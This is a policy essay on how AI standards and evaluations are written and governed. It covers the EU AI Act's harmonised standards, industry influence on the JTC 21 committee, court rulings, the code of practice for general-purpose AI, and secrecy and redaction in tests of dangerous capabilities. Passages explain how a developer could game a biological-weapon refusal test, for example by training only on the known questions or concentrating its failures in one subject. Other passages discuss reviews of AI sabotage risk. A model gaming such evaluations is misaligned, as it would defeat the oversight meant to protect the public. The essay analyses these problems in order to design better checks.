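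If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, subject to a vote by a committee of member states. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. FERC has no such fallback when the electricity industry fails to agree on a standard. But CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by February 2026, when the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It was confident that it had the expertise to review standards, but writing them would take much more expertise.

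Once a standard has been cited, Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets a member state or the European Parliament formally object to it. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so the institution that approved the standard also rules on the objection. A job applicant whom the software has unfairly rejected cannot use this procedure, but can still sue the employer for discrimination, because the presumption covers only the requirements of the AI Act. The presumption therefore weakens an injured person's case much less than the certificate in California's March 2025 bill would have.

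### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the first standards and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and gives the missing standards as one reason for postponing its rules. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

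Elected legislators decided to postpone the requirements, but the private committee's delay in finishing the standards had left them little choice. Without the postponement, companies would have faced vague requirements with no agreed way to meet them. A committee that controls when a standard is ready therefore has some influence over when the law takes effect.

People disagree about what caused the delay. Commission officials told a JTC 21 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed the work because they preferred to write standards at ISO. The interviewees gave no direct proof, and a shortage of experts would have caused delays anyway.

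In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry was positive, there would be no formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

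MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the standards projects immediately asked for the consensus procedure to be restored after the boards handed the drafts to "handpicked experts". CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers and workers, and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone.

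The enquiry is much less useful under the shorter procedure, because a serious flaw found in the draft may not be fixed until the next version. Meanwhile, the Commission can cite the flawed version, which gives it legal force. The Commission's own review therefore matters more when there is no formal vote.

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one AI standard, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for the management system of an organisation that provides AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The standard helps the company with the ranking software organise its procedures, but JTC 21 was still developing the standards for the harder questions about bias and acceptable risk.

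That month the Commission also proposed a new law on standards to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that it would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also let other standards organisations contribute, which could bring in more expertise, though some of them may have weaker rules on who takes part. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which represents parts of the IT sector.

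### The democratic-deficit debate

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the accountability objection in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they argued that standards bodies would probably do the real rule-making, because companies would find it easier and safer to follow a standard than to interpret vague legal requirements. They objected that the Parliament would have no binding veto over the standards and that consumer groups were poorly placed to influence them.

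Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, observed that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards mostly dealt with product safety, where people largely agree on the goal, as with steam boilers, but people may disagree about what counts as treating job applicants fairly.

Suppose the ranking software shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. Women's rate is 80 per cent of men's. JTC 21 could write three kinds of rule:

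| Rule in the standard | Who decides what is fair | Result for this software |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rate must be at least 90 per cent of men's | JTC 21 | Fails |
| The company must measure the ratio and set a suitable limit | The company | Passes if the company chooses 75 per cent |
| The company must measure the ratio by a fixed method and publish it | Employers, regulators and staff | Depends on what they accept |

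Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, set out these options in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*. They object to the first because standards bodies' technical discussions tend to exclude the public, so the bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle such questions. They found that one major standards body had usually recorded existing consensus instead of making its own judgements. Where no consensus exists, that approach leads to the second option, which leaves the decision to AI developers and gives everyone else a false sense of safety. They prefer the third, ethical disclosure by default, because it gives the facts to people closer to the decision.

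Disclosure would help a works council negotiating with an employer, or a regulator looking for discrimination. It would help the applicant less, since an employer who sees the figure of 80 per cent may simply accept it. Disclosure also works better for local decisions than for dangers many people share. If a developer published the chance that its model would help someone make a biological weapon, no employer or town council could decide for everyone at risk whether to accept it.

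*Standardised bias*, an essay in the journal Internet Policy Review, reports that experts have not settled how to detect and reduce bias, so people with different interests may be unable to reach a consensus. In a January 2025 draft of its revised request, the Commission acknowledged the problem of writing fundamental rights into technical standards.

Some critics of the system work in it. Natalia Giorgi, who represents European trade unions in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. But Giorgi also saw an advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because a law containing them all would be even more complex. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards usually regulate a process more than its outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. For example, a company could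 follow every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system.

The Commission, the system's main defender, argues that it controls each stage by requesting the standards, monitoring the drafting and assessing the result. It adds that companies need the legal certainty of standards and that translating the law into technical specifications requires industry's expertise. This defence is good where the law already contains the value judgement and the standard only specifies how to measure compliance. Where the law sets no limit beyond "acceptable", the Commission has little law to check the standard against, much as the SEC would if it had to review an AI body's tests. The Commission could reduce the problem by setting the limits itself in its requests, because it answers to an elected Parliament that can dismiss it.

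BEUC, the European consumer organisation, proposes a different remedy in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024). It wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check each proposed product law, before it is adopted, for gaps that would hand lawmaking to standards bodies. This would address the problem earlier, while legislators are choosing a word like "acceptable".

### Who sits on JTC 21

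CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. To find out, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had named in posts, and checked other online material such as conference profiles. It identified 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
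|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory's headline figure of 55 per cent combines corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most companies had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

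The Observatory admits that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the Observatory missed 57 of them. The share from corporations and consultancies could then be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 57 belonged to that group, to 67.5 per cent, if all of them did. The Observatory saw no reason to expect people who advertise on LinkedIn to differ from those who don't, but consultants, who need to attract clients, probably mention such work there more often than civil servants do.

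In its 2025 response the Commission accepted that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants on the Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, people from outside the corporations would have made up 62 per cent of the list. A consultant may be independent or speaking for a paying client, and the committee does not require consultants to disclose their clients publicly. The questionnaire results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders cannot check who answered or how the task group sorted them.

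CEN and CENELEC defend JTC 21's record in their 2025 statement by saying that the committee has attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, though that history is short. The roles that civil-society groups hold in the committee are stronger evidence. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and a representative of small businesses convenes the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. The Commission adds that JTC 21 has far more experts in fundamental rights than committees on other products do.

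The national standards bodies hold the votes, which neither count covers. The groups that the EU funds to represent consumers and workers have no vote. The Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members of the French, British and Dutch committees on AI, and that only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries make similar arguments before realising that "they all have the same line manager".

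CEN and CENELEC divide their votes between countries. This stops any one country from dominating, but a company or industry present in most of them could still do so. Under FSC's three chambers, by contrast, a timber company gains little by joining through several countries.

Publishing each expert's employer would help outsiders notice this. The Commission says even its own officials cannot see experts' employers on the committee's platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to a conflict-of-interest rule, but requiring experts to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody.

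### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice changed the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had bought crushed rock to go under the floors of a building in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that swelled and cracked the floors. A harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret it. The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it had the power to interpret a text that a private body had written.

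In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice decided that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard, though drafted by a private body, is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The Court reasoned that companies gain legal rights by following the standard, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors its development. However, it also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract with the builder.

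The ruling strengthened the case for public control. If the standards are law partly because the Commission monitors them, the Commission cannot easily disclaim responsibility for how private bodies write them. The Commission later published its guidance on checking standards, and it now cites the standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. But in January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced "or the way in which they produce it". When the Ombudsman asked how this fitted the ruling, the Commission accepted that it had a duty of "detailed monitoring" but maintained that the content was a matter for the standards bodies.

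*Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024) concerned public access to the text of harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that had won the right to post standards incorporated into US law, joined an Irish group in asking the Commission for four of them, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell standards. A lower EU court agreed in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

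The Commission holds that the right to request a standard's text begins when the Commission cites the standard, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. Anyone could therefore request the text of EN 18286 from October 2026, but by then it was too late to influence its content. Drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain closed, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In 2025 it suggested that anyone interested could join a national standards body, but some of these bodies charge for membership.

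Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and membership lists. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had given their texts a meaningful review. But she encouraged it to press them to be more open and suggested ways to do so.

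This decision helps the Commission answer the objection about accountability more than the one about capture. An ombudsman can establish that officials review the standards properly, but without a public record of who proposed which clause, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts who wrote a standard were protecting their employers.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

None of these standards directly covers frontier models such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. Providers can instead rely on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 under Article 56.

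The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Most were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, and one, Marietje Schaake, was a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The chairs published the first draft in November 2024 and revised it in public over the following months. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the finished code was an adequate way to comply.

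The Act offers three routes to a detailed text:

| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts in JTC 21 | The Commission | Independent chairs |
| Who decides on it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission and a committee of member states | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
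| Used for AI by October 2026 | One standard, on quality management | None | One code, in three chapters |

The chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most capable models to assess dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. But the independent chairs' rules let each developer define its own tiers of risk, and require it to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For the hypothetical test of 200 questions about biological weapons, the developer would therefore choose the pass mark and justify it to the AI Office.

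Campaigners complained that the companies also had privileged access to the chairs. The AI Office had invited model providers to workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants did not attend. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes its conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) adds that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code.

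When it set up the process, the AI Office explained the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to the providers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another of the chairs, defended the code as a chance to make mostly non-European companies follow basic rules and reduce risks that they were uniquely placed to address.

The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, and minutes let others see some of what they said. But others can read the minutes only after the chairs have heard the companies' account of what is feasible, with nobody else in the room to question it. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The campaigners feared this kind of change, but the workshops may not have caused it. The chairs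 may have wanted a shorter code that concentrated on extreme dangers.

The signatures suggest that the code made real demands that the industry could tolerate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office can ask it to show how it does so.

The process took less than a year, while JTC 21 took more than three years after the Commission's first request to produce one cited standard. The public could also follow it more easily, since they knew who the chairs were and could compare successive drafts. But participants other than the chairs had no vote, so a consumer group had even less formal power than it would have had in a national standards body. The chairs answered to the AI Office, which had selected them.

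If the Commission later requests standards for general-purpose models, drafting would move from the code of practice's named chairs to a committee whose members' employers are not public. Developers that followed the resulting standard would also gain a presumption of conformity, which the code does not give them.

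## Hazardous information and open deliberation

Public comment, balanced boards and government review work only if people can read a standard and the reasons for it. But parts of an AI standard could help an attacker. In the hypothetical test from earlier sections, a model passes by refusing at least 190 of 200 direct questions about biological weapons. The full list of questions would show an attacker which knowledge experts think is worth guarding. It would also let a developer train its model to refuse those 200 questions and little else.

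Replacing test questions resolves the concern that models were trained on them, but a question that hints at a dangerous method remains dangerous after it is replaced. Verifiers and developers also withhold information because it is commercially valuable, and readers cannot tell from a redacted paragraph whether the text was removed for safety or commercial reasons.

### Sorting the contents of a standard

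Most of a standard is harmless to publish. A private verifier that adopted the 200-question test could sort its contents like this:

| Part of the standard | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a catastrophe that the verifier accepts | Public | It is a value judgement and no use to an attacker |
| Which models must take the test, and how often | Public | People need to see which models escape it |
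| Who drafted it, who voted, who employs them, and which objections they rejected | Public | Outsiders need this to look for capture |
| The method (direct questions, each asked once) and the pass mark of 190 | Public | Critics can judge both without seeing a question |
| The subjects of the questions | Summary: the number of questions on each broad subject | A detailed list would show which steps experts think matter most |
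| The guide to grading partial answers | Summary | The full guide contains examples of dangerous answers |
| A model's results | Summary: the score on each broad subject | Details would show attackers where the model is weak |
| The questions and the model's answers | Restricted | They could help attackers, and developers could train on them |
| How the verifier stores the questions | Restricted | It would help a thief |

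The biologist who commented on this test could still object that a user could split a question into innocent-looking steps and that ten dangerous answers are too many, because raising either objection requires knowing only the test's method and pass mark.

The summaries would support further objections. Suppose the 200 questions cover 20 subjects, with ten questions on each. A model could answer every question on one subject, refuse all the others and score exactly 190. Anyone who knew how many questions each subject had could notice this and ask for a separate limit on each subject, without knowing what the subjects were. Outsiders still could not judge whether the questions were good.

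Some thresholds are harder to publish than a pass mark. A developer's safety framework might require new safeguards once a model can complete a particular laboratory task, and naming the task would reveal which step experts think holds attackers back. The developer could publish the level of risk it accepts and restrict access to the task's description. The public would then have to trust someone else's judgement that the task matches that level of risk.

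A duty to publish everything can also move decisions out of public view. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 text of SB 813 required the state commission to publish its standards. The summary mentions no exception for hazardous material. The commission would presumably have kept test questions out of its standards and left auditors to write them, so no public body would have approved them, even though they determine how hard the test is.

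### Confidential rules for power grids and nuclear plants

NERC, the power grid's standard-setter, has a special procedure for national security threats that involve confidential information. Its board orders the work, usually after a warning from the US or Canadian government, and its staff choose drafters who have security clearances or will sign confidentiality agreements. Only companies that would have to comply and whose representatives have signed such agreements may comment on the draft. They see the requirements but not the threat that justifies them, and the industry also votes without seeing the threat. Government regulators must still approve the result.

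NERC's confidential process keeps the vote and the government's veto but lets only the regulated companies comment. If the worry is capture, they are the worst group to have sole access to a draft. The process also suits AI badly. A power company has to read a rule to follow it, so NERC hides the threat and shows companies the requirement. In an AI test, the questions are the secret, and developers are among the people who must not see them, so outside reviewers would have to come from somewhere other than the industry.

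Nuclear security is a closer match. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, defines a "design basis threat", the kind of attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. It tightened the definition in 2003 through orders whose details were restricted. In 2005 Congress told it to revise the definition through public rule-making, and the commission published a draft, took comments and issued a final rule in 2007. The public text describes the attackers in general terms, such as whether they might have an insider's help or use a vehicle bomb. Restricted documents contain the specifics, such as the number of attackers and their weapons.

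People without security clearances could still argue about one of the most important choices, because the scope of the threat was public. Campaigners wanted nuclear plants to be able to defend against air attacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused and gave its reasons. The campaigners sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the commission's decision in 2009. Although they lost, they knew what had been decided and who was responsible.

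In 2006 GAO, Congress's auditor, which could read the restricted part of the rule, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had first recommended a tougher definition of the threat plants must defend against. The staff changed some recommendations after the nuclear industry objected, for example to the inclusion of certain weapons. The commission's officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process created the appearance that the commission had based the definition on what companies thought they could feasibly defend against rather than on the threat itself. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public rule. An AI verifier that showed developers its restricted thresholds in draft would invite the same suspicion, and a reviewer with access, like GAO, would be needed to confirm or dispel it.

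### Cleared review and delayed release

A cleared reviewer may read restricted material because a government has vetted them or because they have signed a confidentiality agreement. One such reviewer can learn a lot from a small sample of a test's questions. Suppose half of the 200 questions are so crude that every model refuses them. A model could answer ten of the other 100 and still pass. That is one serious question in ten, twice the one in twenty that a reader would expect from the pass mark. A reviewer who read ten questions picked at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no crude ones.

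Cleared reviewers cannot freely share what they learn. A consumer advocate with access to the questions could vote against the test but could not tell consumers exactly why. Whoever grants access can also refuse it to critics. Few people can judge a question about biological weapons, so the reviewers would often be former colleagues of the drafters.

A simpler tool is to delay publication. Since 1979 New York has required companies that run college admission tests to release questions after students have taken them, so that critics can look for errors and bias. An AI verifier could likewise publish questions when it retires them. On the day it adopts the test, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Anyone could then check that the released questions were the ones the verifier had used.

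Delayed release of test questions works well for many tests of hacking skill, because software makers eventually fix the flaws the questions rely on. It does not work for biological questions that will be as useful to an attacker in ten years as they are today. It also comes too late to stop a bad test, since the models that passed will have been on sale for months.

### Who checks a redaction

The remaining tool is redaction. Section 8898.3 of the signed SB 813 lets an IVO redact the annual report it must submit to the agency and the Legislature where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In any published version, the IVO must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years.

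The clause treats a trade secret and a danger to the public as equally good reasons for withholding text. It also applies to the documents an IVO gives the state, so legislators may receive a summary with the most important lines missing. Nobody has to check that an IVO's reasons are true, and the section does not specify who may ask for the original. California's Government Operations Agency could close some of these gaps by refusing to designate any IVO that would not show agency staff the full text.

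Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would have an independent evaluator check developers' own risk reports. The evaluator would receive the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and be able to question the company. It would then publish a review covering, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the redacted text mattered to the conclusions. It could not disclose confidential information, such as national security matters or a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise it could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it.

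METR has already done much of this voluntarily. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later model, discusses five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Such a statement helps readers judge how far to trust the published text without revealing any secrets.

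A reviewer of redactions sees only what a company has written down and then removed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included evidence that it had left out. A company that wanted to hide something would therefore have a better chance of doing so by omitting it than by redacting it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave one of its Claude models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review, produced in 24 minutes, called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but it also described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and listed a fully redacted incident among the most informative.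 Anthropic published the criticisms. The model could search far more of the record than a visiting evaluator could, but it is no substitute for an outsider, because Anthropic had trained it, decided what it could read and was free to ignore its review.

### METR's November 2026 assessment

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

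Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Where possible, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

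The missing evidence matters because the public evidence leaves the rate so uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times the earlier pace or as high as three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had also redacted its analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Someone trying to decide whether the trend is dangerous would want to read that analysis first.

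METR's work also gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a published text with the private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

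The public sentence was not false, and the private report also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low. But the edit removed doubt in a way that reassured readers. A published threshold is of limited use if the company alone decides how to describe a measurement very close to it.

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a commercial reason and, for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, also a safety reason. The company's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods for faster research would work against that. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead would redact the same paragraphs and could give the same explanation.

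A British parliamentary committee tested the explanation by asking for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

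The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He accepted the case against publication but argued that it did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Members of Parliament do not build AI models, so the danger of helping a rival is much smaller than with publication. A leak is still a real risk in a committee with many members and staff, but a company can reduce it by letting only a few of them read the text in a closed room.

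Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and supported a call for Congress to subpoena the full version. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for data, and a company that expected every document to become public would probably refuse more of them. If the law required access, as Anthropic's own framework proposes, evaluators would not have to agree to withhold information in order to get it.

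### The undisclosed federal testing framework

The Trump administration has withheld much more of its own rules. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would examine advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 August that officials had gone through the draft framework that day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the White House had no plans to publish it.

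Some of the secrecy fits the distinction above. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks for a model's hacking ability are classified, and attackers or developers could exploit them. The threshold that determines which models the framework covers is also classified. That is harder to justify, though a precise measure of hacking skill might reveal something about the benchmarks. The framework itself is not classified, but an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

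So by the government's own judgement, national security does not require it to hide the document. Officials also briefed some companies on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and in September Axios reported that companies had sent back edits. By then, companies that had seen the document were relying largely on memory. Some affected companies could therefore comment, but consumer groups, independent researchers and companies that had not been briefed could not. NERC's confidential procedure creates a similar imbalance, but only for national security threats.

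The leaked details appear to belong in the public rows of the table. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Exempting open models is a choice about scope, much like excluding air attacks from the nuclear rule, and people could debate it without learning anything about hacking. The September report adds that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before their release.

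Secrecy may also make the framework less effective. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, argues that an unpublished testing regime offends the rule of law. Since the government had already used export controls to take models off the market in June, a developer had reason to treat the review as more than voluntary.

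The government now publishes less about the results too. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the federal testing unit CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration carried out the order. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies, complaining, according to TechRadar, that they had disclosed almost nothing about who takes part, how officials select companies or what law authorises the reviews. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

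The administration can fairly reply that companies join voluntarily and that officials need room to change a new process quickly, but neither point explains why some companies are allowed to read the rules and the public is not.

### Telling hazard from commercial secrecy

Outsiders cannot read a withheld document, but they can ask who is allowed to, and the answer suggests why it was withheld. If only vetted reviewers may see it, and they include people with no ties to the industry, its author is probably worried about attackers. If customers may see it under a confidentiality agreement but rivals may not, the worry is probably commercial. If some regulated companies have seen it and the public has not, as with the federal framework, neither explanation fits well, and officials may want to avoid criticism.

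Stated reasons for redactions help more when the author has to give one for each redaction. Section 8898.3 requires an IVO to describe and justify what it removes, and the agency could also require separate labels for trade secrets and public safety. An IVO could still mislabel a trade secret as a hazard, but a cleared reviewer could check that specific claim. In METR's review of the sabotage report, readers could tell from the labels alone that four in five redactions had nothing to do with public safety.

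Commercial secrets also differ from hazardous information in how long they need protection. A training method is usually worth less to a rival after a year or two, so a company that withholds one for commercial reasons should be able to name a release date. A reviewer can also disclose, without revealing any content, whether the missing passages are more alarming than the published ones. If they usually are, the author is probably protecting its reputation, whatever reasons it gives for withholding them.

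These signs are only clues, and the hard cases are those like Anthropic's, in which one fact is both valuable and possibly dangerous to spread. An outsider may not need to know why a verifier wants secrecy. Courts regularly order companies to show trade secrets to an opponent's lawyers and experts, who may use them only in the case. A legislature could similarly deny any legal benefit to a certificate unless the verifier has shown the complete standard to a public official and an independent reviewer. A verifier could accept that condition whether it was protecting hazardous information or a trade secret.

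In California, the five-year rule might already help someone harmed by an AI system that an IVO had assessed. If the developer used the audit in its defence, the injured person's lawyer could ask the court for the unredacted standard. But the rule covers only documents that the IVO prepared for its annual report, which need only summarize its methods, so the rule might not cover the test questions.
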